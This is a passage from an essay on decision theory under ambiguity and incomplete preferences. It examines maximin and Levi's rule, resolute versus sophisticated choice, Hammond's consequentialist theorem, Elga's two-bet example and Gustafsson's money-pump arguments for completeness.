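3. At the start, looking is therefore worth 0.05 to the agent, and buying at once is worth 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. It buys at once.

The agent has refused free information. It has also passed up something better, as we can see by listing all its plans.

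| Plan | Value if E has probability 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Look, then buy either way | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Look, then buy only after heads | −0.025 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Look, then buy only after tails | 0.225 | 0.10 | −0.025 |
| Look, then take 0.05 either way | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Looking first and then buying either way beats buying at once under every model. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that maximin never selects an option that another beats under every model. An agent that could commit to one of these five plans would therefore not buy at once. The maximin agent cannot commit, and it buys at once because it knows that it would refuse the bet after looking.

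Levi's rule gives a different result. For each model, assume the agent's later choices are the best ones under that model. If q is between 0.40 and 0.60, the agent buys after either result, and looking is worth 0.15. If q is above 0.60, it buys only after heads, and looking is worth 0.5q − 0.15, which is more than 0.15. If q is below 0.40, it buys only after tails, and by symmetry looking is again worth more than 0.15. Looking is therefore worth at least 0.15 under every model, while buying at once is worth 0.10. Since buying at once isn't best under any model, the agent looks first.

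This is I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence, applied to each model separately. Levi's agent may not know which later choice to make, but under each of its models, it is better to look at the evidence first.

### Preferences that do not reverse

Before it sees the coin, the maximin agent values buying D for 0.35 at 0.15, so it prefers buying it to a sure 0.05. It also knows that it will reverse this preference whether the coin lands heads or tails.

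An agent with a unanimity preference can't be in this position, provided that it updates in the right way. Suppose it will learn which of the events E1, …, En has happened, and every model gives each of them a positive probability. When the agent learns which one it is, it updates each model separately by the usual rule for conditional probability, and it keeps them all. Under any one model, the expected utility of an option f is then a weighted average:

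EU(f) = P(E1) × EU(f given E1) + … + P(En) × EU(f given En)

Suppose the agent foresees preferring g to f whatever it learns. Then, under every model, g has higher expected utility than f after each possible piece of evidence. Every term in the sum for g is larger than the matching term for f, so EU(g) is greater than EU(f) under every model. The agent therefore already prefers g, so it can't now prefer f.

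Positive probability matters because conditioning on evidence means dividing by its probability. If the evidence has probability zero under some model, that model can't be updated this way, and the agent needs another way to choose a replacement.

The agent also needs to keep every model, because dropping those that predicted the evidence badly can bring reversals back. Suppose it will learn whether E1 or E2 has happened. The first model gives E1 a probability of 90%, and under this model f is worse than g by 1 after E1 and better by 20 after E2. The second model swaps the two events, so it gives E2 a probability of 90%, and f is worse by 1 after E2 and better by 20 after E1. Beforehand, f is better by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1 under both models, so the agent prefers f. If it then keeps only the model that predicted the evidence better, it will prefer g after either event.

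Suppose the agent considers replacing g with f only if E happens. Under each model, this changes expected utility by P(E) × [EU(f given E) − EU(g given E)], which is the equation from the independence proof with P(E) in place of p. So the agent will prefer f to g after learning E exactly when it now prefers to make the replacement. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, cite a proof by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci that includes a converse. If an agent's unanimity preferences are consistent over time in this way, and its later preferences ignore what would have happened had E been false, then those later preferences come from updating each model separately.

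### When the agent has no preference

These proofs show that an agent can have incomplete preferences that satisfy independence and never undergo a foreseen reversal, which is an advantage over maximin. But the proofs do not rule out a preference disappearing without reversing. In the coin example, the agent at first prefers buying D for 0.35 to a sure 0.05, since buying D is better by 0.10 under every model. After heads it has no preference between them, because buying is better if q is above 0.40 and worse if q is below. After tails it has no preference either, and it can foresee all this before the toss.

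What the agent does then depends on how it chooses between incomparable options, which its preferences don't settle. Levi's rule allows it to buy or to take 0.05 after either result. Taking 0.05 after heads is best if q is below 0.40, and taking 0.05 after tails is best if q is above 0.60, so no single model supports doing both. But if the agent applies the rule to each later choice separately, the rule allows it to do both. If it does, it ends up with 0.05 for certain when it could have had 0.10 by buying immediately. The figure of 0.15 depends on the agent using the same model after heads as after tails, which the rule does not require.

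This can't happen if the agent applies Levi's rule once, to all five plans together. The three plans in which it looks and then buys after at least one result are each best under some model, so they are admissible, while buying at once and always taking 0.05 are not. In *Decision Theories for Some IPs*, Seidenfeld (2007) warns that an agent with several models will generally get different results from choosing among whole plans than from choosing step by step. He uses a simpler version of the coin example, in which the agent looks at the coin and then picks between D and a sure 0.40. If it could commit beforehand, it would take D, but under many rules it ends up with the 0.40.

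Levi supplements his own rule with one of this kind, letting an agent pick among its admissible options by a secondary criterion, such as the highest minimum expected utility. He insists that this is not pessimism, because the agent has already taken all its probabilities into account and is only seeking some further attractive feature. But in the coin example, the supplement makes the agent take 0.05 after either heads or tails. If the agent foresees this, looking is worth 0.05 under every model, and the agent buys at once, as the maximin agent did.

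The supplement also makes the agent violate independence. Bradley notes that Levi's rule does so once maximin breaks the ties. With the Ellsberg urn, for example, the tie-break leads the agent to make the two choices that Ellsberg described. An agent that falls back on a default option whenever it lacks a preference can run into similar problems. Money pumps against incomplete preferences exploit the agent's freedom to choose either option when it lacks a preference between them.

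Bastianello and colleagues look for a safe way to use maximin where unanimity gives no answer. They compare the models to a board of experts, each with a veto, and note that if the board falls back on its most pessimistic expert, it can make decisions that it foresees regretting. They propose adding experts until the set is "rectangular", which means that it includes every combination of one expert's view of how likely each piece of evidence is with any expert's view of what would follow from it. The view of what would follow can come from a different expert for each piece of evidence.

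In the coin example, this would add a model in which E has a probability of 0.25 after heads and 0.75 after tails. Under that model D is worth only 0.25, so buying it at once for 0.40 is a bad deal. The maximin agent now looks first, takes 0.05 after either result, and never has to change its mind. It is consistent only because it allows that a fair coin might carry information about E. It has also lost its original preference for D, and it settles for 0.05 even though the plan of looking and buying is worth 0.15 under every one of its original models.

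An agent that keeps its original models could secure the 0.15 by looking at the coin and then buying as planned. To do this, the maximin agent would have to act against its later preference. The agent with incomplete preferences would not, because however the coin lands, it prefers neither buying nor refusing.

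## The case for keeping to one's plans

On McClennen's view, the maximin agent in the coin example could rationally look first and then buy as planned. His theory of resolute choice, set out most fully in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, allows an agent to violate independence, choose the whole plan it likes best and carry it out.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes how a resolute agent decides. It considers every outcome it could reach by following some plan, works out which of these it would choose if it could have any of them, and adopts a plan that leads there. It then makes each move in the plan. A resolute agent compares all the available plans, whereas a sophisticated agent first discards those it expects to abandon.

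### The trees again

In both the settling tree and the lock-in tree, the Allais agent most wants a 10% chance of $5 million at no cost. It can get this by waiting and then taking Y if E happens.

| Agent | Settling tree | Lock-in tree |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11% chance of $1 million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated | $10, plus an 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million, less $10 |
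| Resolute | 10% chance of $5 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

The resolute agent also does well in the cases about information. If someone offers to tell it whether E has happened, it can listen and take Y regardless. A resolute maximin agent that pays a dollar for the flexible bet on Ellsberg's urn then bets on black, so it gets the bet it paid for. In the coin example, it looks, buys and gets the 0.15. Resoluteness does not guarantee dynamic substitution, but McClennen thinks that principle begs the question.

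Keeping to the plan violates separability, since the agent takes Y after E even though it would take X if offered only the choice between them. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice, so a defender of resoluteness has to explain why a branch that did not occur should still affect the agent's choice.

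### A bargain between earlier and later selves

McClennen's own explanation appeals to mutual benefit. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he objects that under the standard theory people must settle for a second-best outcome, because they can treat a rule as no more than a maxim. That paper is about rules that people share, but he had already made much the same argument about a single person at different times.

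In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Piper finds that McClennen's argument supports keeping to a resolution if the agent's earlier and later selves both see that breaking it would have bad consequences, or if both would rather keep it than suffer the effects of being in conflict with each other.

In the lock-in tree, if the earlier self can't trust the later one to take Y, it pays $10 to force that choice. The later self then gets Y less $10 if E happens. Both would be better off if the later self could be relied on to take Y without being forced, since they would have the same prizes and keep the $10.

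The settling tree does not fit. Suppose the agent waits. If E happens, the later self would rather have the $1,000,010 from settling than Y. If E doesn't happen, it would rather have the $10 from settling than nothing. So either way the later self wishes the agent had settled, and only the earlier self wanted to wait. Resoluteness here gives the earlier self what it wanted, and the later self gains nothing by going along with it.

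Piper argues that resolute choice can be justified even when neither of her conditions holds. McClennen resists separating it from practical advantage. But without a gain to both selves, an agent in the settling tree needs some other reason to take Y.

### Risks already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argues for keeping to one's plans. An agent with the Allais preferences cares about how the branches of a gamble combine, and Machina sees no reason why it should stop caring once chance has ruled some of them out. The agent ran an 89% risk of getting nothing. That risk is over, but Machina describes it as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant.

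On this view, the agent's original ranking of plans determines what it should prefer after E. It preferred the plan that leads to Y over the plan that leads to X, so now that it has borne the risk that both plans carried, it prefers Y and has no temptation to overcome. Critics see a conflict only because they assume that the agent will compare X and Y as if it had just come across them.

This kind of reasoning is most convincing in cases of fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an example from Peter Diamond, in which someone must give a single good to either Robbie or Bobbie and thinks it fairest to toss a coin. Suppose the coin favours Robbie. If only the remaining possibilities matter, the decision maker again faces a choice between giving the good to Robbie outright and tossing a coin, and so should toss again. The same would be true after every toss, and nobody would ever get the good.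 The obvious answer is that Robbie should get the good because Bobbie has already had his chance.

Bobbie's lost chance explains why it is now fair to give the good to Robbie. It is harder to explain why the Allais agent, having escaped an 89% risk of getting nothing, should be more willing to run a further 1-in-11 risk of getting nothing. Machina's defenders can reply that this is simply what it is to have non-separable preferences, and that anyone who insists on separability after E has assumed what they set out to prove. I find no fault in that reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to have such preferences.

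### Buchak's risk-weighted preferences

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers such a reason in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Expected utility theory weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak adds a function r, where r(p) is the weight an agent gives to a probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome, then adding each further step up in utility multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far. If a gamble yields either a prize or nothing, and nothing has a utility of zero, the gamble is worth r(p) × u(prize), where p is the probability of winning.

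To see how this produces the Allais preferences, let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.5. Suppose the agent weights small chances at half their probability and a 10/11 chance at 0.6.

- X, the sure million, is worth 1.
- Y, the 10/11 chance of $5 million, is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.
- An 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.
- A 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075.

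The agent prefers X to Y, but prefers an 11% chance of Y to an 11% chance of X. It cares only about money and dislikes giving up a certainty.

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, explains why Buchak thinks this is rational. Buchak treats gambles purely as means to good outcomes and holds that one gamble can be better than another only if it has a better outcome in some possible state of the world. Within that limit, agents may pursue their ends differently, with some putting more weight on avoiding bad results and others on the chance of very good ones.

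R. A. Briggs objected in 2015 that a risk-weighted agent can follow a dominated plan, as the sophisticated agent does when it pays to lock in Y. Briggs also argued that such an agent loses a valuable way of simplifying its decisions. Buchak replied that neither objection shows that the agent is irrational, though she granted that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

A resolute agent avoids the dominated plan because it doesn't pay to lock in Y. But resoluteness makes the decision tree even harder to simplify. Any agent that violates independence has to look ahead to the end of its tree because, as LaValle warned, it can't safely replace a later part with a sum of money it considers equally good. A resolute agent also has to remember which branches it can no longer reach, since they determine whether it should take X or Y.

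### What counts as the agent's ends

Thoma asks whether decision trees can show that an agent needs separable preferences to pursue its ends well. She argues that the answer depends on which of the agent's attitudes define those ends.

If the agent's ends include its preferences among the gambles that are still open, it should take X once E has happened. Doing so abandons its original plan, but the gambles it compared when it made that plan are no longer available. If its ends instead include its preferences among the gambles open at the start, it should take Y, and nothing requires it to follow its preference between X and Y considered on their own. A critic who faults the agent both for leaving its plan and for ignoring its present preference is switching between these two accounts. If both kinds of preference count, the agent must compromise between them, but it still has no reason to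 change its preferences to remove the conflict.

Both accounts have another drawback for anyone who wants general rules about risk. If preferences about gambles are ends in themselves, an agent with a strong enough desire for certainty can rationally choose a sure result over a gamble that gives it something better in every state. Thoma therefore considers a third account, in which only preferences about outcomes matter.

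This account does rule out paying $10 to lock in Y, since the free plan leaves the agent $10 richer whatever happens. Seidenfeld answers that the free plan was not available to an agent that would later have taken X. Thoma replies that the plan was unavailable only because the agent insists on following its later preference, and that nothing requires the agent to do so if only outcomes matter.

Her example is the Cookie Monster, which wants only cookies and must choose between 40 of them for sure and a coin toss for 100. Either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue cookies. If so, the Cookie Monster can rationally take the gamble even when it prefers the safe option. The Allais agent may likewise take Y when it prefers X, and so avoid the $10 fee without becoming an expected utility maximiser.

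This is probably the best defence of acting against one's preference, but it supports resoluteness less than it appears to. The agent could also avoid the fee by declining to pay and then taking X. That goes against its initial preference rather than its later one, and Thoma's argument permits it just as readily. If preferences among gambles have so little authority, the agent has no special reason to carry out the plan it liked best at the start. Thoma concludes only that rationality is more permissive than expected utility theory, and in the end endorses none of the three accounts.

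### Changing a preference or acting against it

Thoma's agent still prefers X when it takes Y, but McClennen's does not. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen holds that adopting a plan changes how the agent judges its later options, so that by the time it can choose between X and Y, it thinks Y is the better choice. The two versions lead to the same behaviour but face different objections, and *Money-Pump Arguments* argues against both.

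Gustafsson argues that an agent cannot justify acting against its overall preferences, because they already take in everything it cares about. McClennen's appeal to mutual benefit does not provide a justification. In the lock-in tree, the agent had a good reason to plan to take Y, since taking Y is better than paying $10 to be forced to take it. But after E has happened, the agent has already kept its $10, and the alternative to Y is now X, which it prefers.

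Changing the preference avoids that objection. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to acquire new preferences to avoid trouble, that only confirms something was wrong with the old ones. This seems right about an agent that replaces its preferences. It has less force against Machina's agent, which preferred all along to take Y after running an 89% risk of getting nothing, and to take X if it had run no such risk.

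Gustafsson also argues that if adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, adopting it is an extra move that belongs in the decision tree. Suppose that talking itself into wanting Y would take effort the agent values at $20. It would do better to pay the $10 to lock Y in, which the resolute agent was supposed to avoid. A plan that leaves the agent unable to do anything else is also an extra move, equivalent to locking Y in for free.

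Rabinowicz considers and rejects a similar complaint, that a resolute agent is like a robot that makes one decision and then runs through the rest. A resolute agent still meets each choice as it comes and could depart from its plan at any of them, so the decision tree is unchanged. This answers the charge that resoluteness removes later choices, but keeping to a plan is still a burden for an agent that finds it hard.

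The agent might simply care about sticking to its plans, but Gustafsson asks why it should once its reasons for making the plan have lapsed. Caring about not being exploited won't help either. Suppose an agent in the lock-in tree hates to pay for what it could have for free. If it declines to pay and E happens, nobody can charge it anything more, so this dislike gives it no reason to refuse X. Because it can foresee that it will take X, it has no way to get Y for free from the outset, and paying $10 for Y is not the kind of payment it hates.

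Gustafsson admits that he substantively limits what an agent may rationally care about, which purely formal decision theory does not do. The limit is too strict if it applies to all caring about the past, because the fairness of giving Robbie the good depends greatly on Bobbie having had an equal chance of it. But a plan that no longer serves a purpose seems much less worth caring about than a fair chance.

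It is also unclear whether the agent must actually have made a plan. Piper quotes McClennen as allowing that an agent may consider what it would have resolved to do if it had thought about the matter beforehand. Some proposals for "updateless" AI agents rest on a similar idea. Awkwardly, if hypothetical plans count, the Allais agent will hardly ever act on its preference for the sure million. An offer of a sure million is very unlikely beforehand, and with the weights used above, the agent would have planned to take Y in response to any offer that unlikely.

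### Cyclic preferences

If keeping to a plan can make the Allais preferences defensible, it may do the same for preferences that few people would want to defend. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth a small cut in pay. But the academic prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay is large enough to outweigh the difference in rank.

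Suppose the academic holds the full professorship, and the dean will confirm it at once for $20. If the academic refuses to pay, the dean will offer the associate post. If the academic declines that too, the last choice is between assistant and full. An academic who reasons backwards expects to choose assistant at the end, and so would accept the associate post before that. The first choice is therefore effectively between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. As long as $20 is too little to reverse the preference for full over associate, the academic pays to keep a job they already hold.

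A resolute academic turns down every offer and keeps the full professorship without losing anything. So if avoiding loss is enough to justify a set of preferences, a resolute agent's cyclic preferences are justified too.

Rabinowicz accepts part of this. He calls a cycle benign if the agent can still say which options are worth choosing when all of them are available. For instance, someone who compares options in pairs by counting the criteria on which each does better may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, yet find all three equally acceptable when choosing among them. That person can pick one and be resolute about it. In a vicious cycle, no option is worth choosing because there is always a better one, so there is no plan to be resolute about. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that every set of options contains at least one worth choosing.

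The Allais agent does not need that assumption, because its preferences are complete and transitive, so any finite set of plans contains one that is at least as good as every other. Resoluteness can therefore help it without helping every agent with cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz also doubts that exploitation was ever the right test. He thinks someone will have to show another way that cyclic preferences are irrational, if they are.

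The defence of keeping to one's plans also works for agents with incomplete preferences. An agent with a preferential gap between two options can keep to its plan without acting against any preference, so it needs less commitment to the plan than the Allais agent, which has to act against a preference it holds at the time. If both kinds of agent can keep to their plans, this defence gives no advantage to those that give up independence.

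### Wise choice

All this assumes that the agent can be resolute if it wants to. Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a form of self-control, which people have to different degrees and which tends to weaken over longer periods, though training may improve it. But he disagrees with McClennen, who seems to suggest that rationality requires it. What an agent should do now depends on its current beliefs and values, and it should take into account whether it can control its later choices.

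Rabinowicz compares an agent at different times to a family with shared property. Of three items, the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader lets her swap x for y, then him y for z, then her z for x, charging a little each time. The family ends up with x again and less money, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences and each made only swaps they wanted. They would do better to coordinate, but Rabinowicz thinks neither is irrational for failing to, and he takes the same view of a person whose earlier and later selves want different things.

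The comparison is fair to an agent that cannot bind its later self. It is less reassuring for an agent that can but doesn't, or for a designer who can decide how much self-control to build in. The family's losses give both a reason to coordinate the agent's choices over time, whether or not we call failing to do so irrational.

Rabinowicz's own proposal, which he calls wise choice, has the agent first ask of each plan whether it would carry the plan out if it adopted it. The agent discards the plans that fail this test and picks the best of the rest. A sophisticated agent asks a similar question but assumes that adopting a plan won't affect its later choices, whereas a wise agent allows that it might. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz describes wise choice as rejecting both the sophisticated chooser's assumption that later preferences are separable and the resolute chooser's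 assumption that a whole decision tree reduces to a single choice among plans.

In the lock-in tree, a wise agent waits and pays nothing if it would keep its resolution to take Y, but pays the $10 if it would give in and take X. It chooses wisely in both cases, and the difference in what it gets comes entirely from its self-control.

Suppose an agent expects to keep its resolution nine times out of ten and otherwise take X. Waiting then gives it a 9% chance of $5 million and a 1.1% chance of $1 million. With the risk weights used earlier, this is worth 0.0505 × 1 + 0.045 × 0.5 = 0.073, compared with 0.075 for locking in Y, before subtracting the fee. The agent will therefore pay the $10 fee unless $10 matters far more to it than to most people choosing between millions. To get Y for free, it must be very reliable at keeping its resolutions and know that it is.

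## The case for giving up neither axiom

Peter Hammond thinks a rational agent should not need to keep resolutions. Its outcome should depend on which lotteries were available to it, not on the order of its choices. He proved that an agent meets this standard in every decision tree only if its preferences satisfy both ordering and independence. On his view, Seidenfeld and McClennen were each willing to give up something a rational agent needs.

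### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, starts from a rule that tells the agent which moves are acceptable at each choice. The rule may allow several moves but must always allow at least one. It has to meet three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree, including purely hypothetical ones.
- Consistency: the rule allows the same moves at a choice whether that choice comes at the start of a tree or late in a larger one.
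- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, the agent may end up with the same lotteries in both.

Consistency amounts to separability, since it stops the rule from taking account of past options or of branches that did not occur.

Comparing two decision trees shows how independence follows. In the first, the agent chooses between a lottery that gives A with probability p and one that gives B with probability p. Both give C otherwise. In the second, the chance event comes first. With probability p the agent gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise it gets C. Both trees make the same two lotteries available, so consequentialism requires the same result in each. Consistency requires the agent to choose between A and B in the second tree as it would if offered only that pair. It must therefore take the lottery with A exactly when it would take A over B.

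The theorem bears on ordering because Hammond reads preferences off choices. X counts as at least as good as Y if the agent may choose X when offered only the two. Completeness then comes for free, since the agent has to do something. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes Kenneth Arrow's remark that "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." The conditions still have to establish transitivity, and the proof has two steps:

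1. Suppose the agent may choose Y from a menu of X, Y and Z. Now offer it either Z or a later choice between X and Y. The same options are available, so Y must still be a possible result. If the agent may also choose X from the pair, X is a possible result of this tree too, so the agent may choose X from the menu.
2. Suppose X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z. The agent may choose something from the menu. If it may choose Z, then by step 1 it may choose Y, and if it may choose Y, it may choose X. So it may always choose X. Now offer it either Y or a later choice between X and Z. X must be a possible result here as well, so the agent may choose X over Z.

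An agent with gaps in its preferences fails this test. Suppose it takes two models seriously, and four options have these expected utilities:

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 11 | 5 |
| A | 10 | 4 |
| A-minus | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 10 |

The agent prefers A-plus to A and A to A-minus, but B is incomparable with all three. If the agent is free to pick either of two incomparable options, it may choose A-minus over B and B over A, but not A-minus over A. The relation that Hammond derives from its choices is therefore intransitive, even though its unanimity preference is transitive.

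Hammond notes that even most critics of expected utility accept ordering, with Levi, Seidenfeld and Bewley as the notable exceptions. He defends consistency as almost a tautology, because an agent that reaches a later choice faces only what remains of the decision tree. If an earlier resolution still matters, he would count keeping or breaking it among the consequences. He defends consequentialism in the same way, but admits that it is empty until someone says what the consequences include.

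Hammond regards the 2022 paper as an advance on his 1988 article *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. Both cover events with unknown probabilities. The 2022 paper rules out incomparable options and the usual preferences in the Allais and Ellsberg cases. Conversely, it proves that any complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence and a strict sure-thing principle can support a rule of the required kind. Adding continuity and a few conditions on how preferences carry over from one state of the world to another gives expected utility.

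Steele criticises Hammond's argument, and even someone who accepts the proof can ask why an agent's outcomes should not depend on the shape of the decision tree. The theorem shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences may end up with different things in differently shaped trees, but not that it is worse off as a result. To find out whether it is, we need to look at what happens when the agent trades.

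### Losing under both models

Suppose the agent holds A and accepts any trade that isn't worse under every one of its models. Someone offers it B for A, and it accepts because B is better under model 2. Someone then offers it A-minus for B, and it accepts because A-minus is better under model 1. The agent has gone from (10, 4) to (9, 3), a loss of 1 under both models, when it could have kept A.

Levi's rule permits both trades if the agent applies it to each choice separately, because B is better than A under model 2 and A-minus is better than B under model 1. The rule would not permit A-minus if the agent chose among all three options at once.

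The agent cannot always stay put. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a decision tree that Gustafsson credits to Hammond, who replied to Seidenfeld in *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988). Suppose B-minus is worth (3, 9). The agent's first move takes it either to a choice between A-minus and B or to a choice between B-minus and A. Either way, it has no preference between its two options, and one of them is a worse version of an option on the other branch.

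The agent could follow a stricter rule, close to Bewley's inertia, and trade only when the trade raises the value of its holdings under both models. It would then be safe from losses of this kind, because no series of such trades could leave it with something worse under either model than what it started with.

But suppose the agent holds A and can get A-plus only by way of B. It refuses to trade A for B because B is worth less than A on model 1. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the agent can see that if it held B, it would refuse to trade it for A-plus. On model 2, B is worth 10 and A-plus only 5. So the agent keeps A, worth (10, 4), when two trades would have brought it A-plus, worth (11, 5).

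An expected utility maximiser avoids both results. If it gave the two models equal weight, it would value A and B at 7, A-minus at 6 and A-plus at 8. It would pass through B to reach A-plus and would never swap B for A-minus. Other weights would change how it ranks B, but it would still end up with A-plus or something it likes more.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga has an example in which the agent can miss a guaranteed profit. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability for an event H ranges from 10% to 80%, and who cares only about money. A bookmaker offers this person two bets, one straight after the other:

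| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet on H | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming and that it will learn nothing about H in between. If H has probability q, the bet against H has an expected value of 15 − 25q dollars, which runs from $12.50 at 10% down to −$5 at 80%. The bet on H has an expected value of 25q − 10 dollars, which runs from −$7.50 up to $10. Each bet on its own has a positive expected value under some of the agent's probabilities and a negative one under others, so the agent may refuse both. It then gets nothing, although accepting both would have paid $5 whether or not H was true.

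An agent doesn't have to accept both bets, since someone sure enough of H does better with the bet on H alone. But whatever single probability the agent assigns to H, at least one of the bets is worth taking, because their expected values add up to $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has precise probabilities.

Levi accepts that his rule permits refusing both bets, and sees no obligation to use the same probability in two separate choices. Elga also quotes a 1984 review in which Seidenfeld declines to say whether refusing to bet either way is cowardly, but is sure that cowards may be rational. Elga admits that he has no further argument against someone who finds such a refusal acceptable. His own sense that it is unacceptable is easier to share when the offers come seconds apart and the agent can add up the payoffs. It is then unclear why an agent would ever assess the bets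 separately.

The obvious remedies have problems. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 45%. But it would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and anyone who thinks the evidence doesn't justify a precise probability should also doubt that it justifies a precise price. Alternatively, the agent could narrow its range to between 60% and 80% after refusing the first bet, so that it accepts the second. Elga answers that, by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho should make someone more confident that it will rain.

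The agent might instead plan to take the second bet if it refuses the first. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She may be offered the bet on H by itself or after refusing the bet against H. Her payoffs and beliefs are the same in both cases, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept in one and leave her free to refuse in the other. He makes the same objection to the view that refusing both bets is irrational as a sequence even though each refusal is rational.

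This argument relies on separability. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also disputes Elga's conclusion.

Elga originally thought that his example also counted against maximin agents. Seidenfeld pressed him on this, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich independently explained the mistake. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) agrees that a maximin agent with foresight takes both bets. If it has accepted the bet against H, it will also accept the bet on H, because doing so turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If it has refused the bet against H, it will also refuse the bet on H, whose lowest value is −$7.50. Its first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so it accepts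 the bet against H.

In this case, the maximin agent, which violates independence, does well, while the agent with incomplete preferences is at risk. Foresight helps the maximin agent because it can predict its later choice exactly. An agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to do this, because its preferences allow either choice.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson does not think the path from A to B to A-minus is enough to show that incomplete preferences are irrational. The agent might turn down A-minus, in which case it has only swapped A for B. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he calls such a pump non-forcing and looks for one that the agent cannot rationally avoid.

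He first argues that the agent should never leave A if it will then have to choose between B and A-minus. Going from A to B to A-minus is irrational as a whole. In his view, a sequence of choices is irrational only if one of those choices is irrational or the agent's beliefs or preferences are, because an agent never chooses a whole sequence at once. By separability, choosing A-minus over B isn't irrational, since the agent doesn't prefer B. The mistake must therefore have been to leave A. Whether leaving A is a mistake can't depend on what the agent actually does next, so it is irrational even for an agent that would have kept B.

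This precaution protects the agent from the simple pump but leads it to pay in a longer one. At each of the first three choices in the tree below, the agent can accept the offer and stop, or go on.

| Choice | Options | Value of what is offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-minus, or go on | (9, 3) |
| 2 | A-minus-minus, or go on | (8, 2) |
| 3 | B, or go on | (4, 10) |
| 4 | A or B-minus | (10, 4) or (3, 9) |

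The agent starts with A and can keep it by going on three times and then choosing it. Reasoning backwards with the precaution gives a different result:

1. At choice 4, the agent prefers neither A nor B-minus, so it might take either.
2. At choice 3, going on might leave it with B-minus, which is worse than B, and can't bring it anything it prefers to B. It takes B.
3. At choice 2, the options are in effect A-minus-minus and B. The agent prefers neither, so it might take either.
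4. At choice 1, going on might leave it with A-minus-minus, which is worse than A-minus, and can't bring it anything it prefers to A-minus. It takes A-minus.

Under both models, the agent has given up 1 to avoid a series of choices in which it could have ended up with A. If its preferences stay the same when it has slightly less money, a longer tree of the same kind can cost it a large sum.

The argument assumes that a gap survives a small loss on either side, which holds for this agent given the numbers above. It also assumes separability, the precaution itself, and backward induction at choices the agent can reach without having acted irrationally. *There are no coherence theorems* emphasises that the conclusion of a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it depends on substantive assumptions like these.

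The precaution is the hardest of them to accept. Suppose the agent knows that it always settles gaps by following model 1. It then knows it would take A at choice 4, so it can safely go on three times. The precaution still requires it to stop at choice 1 and pay for protection against something it knows it won't do. Gustafsson replies that his argument for the precaution makes no assumptions about what the agent believes. That is true, but it seems more like a reason to doubt the argument than a reason to pay. He grants that the argument would fail if the agent were rationally required to follow its tie-breaking rule, but says this requirement would conflict with separability, which he defends in his case against resolute choice.

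Rabinowicz rejects a different step, arguing that a sequence of choices can be irrational even though no choice in it is. His example has the same structure as this one, with an agent undecided between one ranking that puts B first and another that puts B last. Trading A for B is right by the first ranking, and trading B for A-minus is right by the second, but making the two trades together is wrong by both. Gustafsson replies that a prohibition can't guide the agent if there is no particular moment at which the agent violates it. But the prohibition could guide the agent's last choice if the agent were allowed to consider that it had turned down A, so this dispute also depends on separability.

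A simpler argument is based only on behaviour and makes no claims about which choices are irrational. A gap matters in practice only if it affects what the agent does, so suppose the agent sometimes swaps A for B and sometimes swaps B for A-minus, but would never swap A for A-minus directly. If its past doesn't affect its choices, it will sometimes make both swaps and end up with A-minus instead of A. If it makes each swap half the time, this happens in a quarter of cases.

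This version doesn't need the precaution, but it works only if the agent's choices vary. An agent that always follows model 1 avoids the loss, but it chooses as if its preferences were complete. Mahtani (2016) argues in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that an agent with a range of probabilities will bet unstably and unpredictably, and uses this against various replies to the two-bets argument. A designer who can set a fixed rule for settling gaps in a system's preferences has less reason to worry about this instability, but must make sure the rule doesn't lead the system to pass up A-plus.

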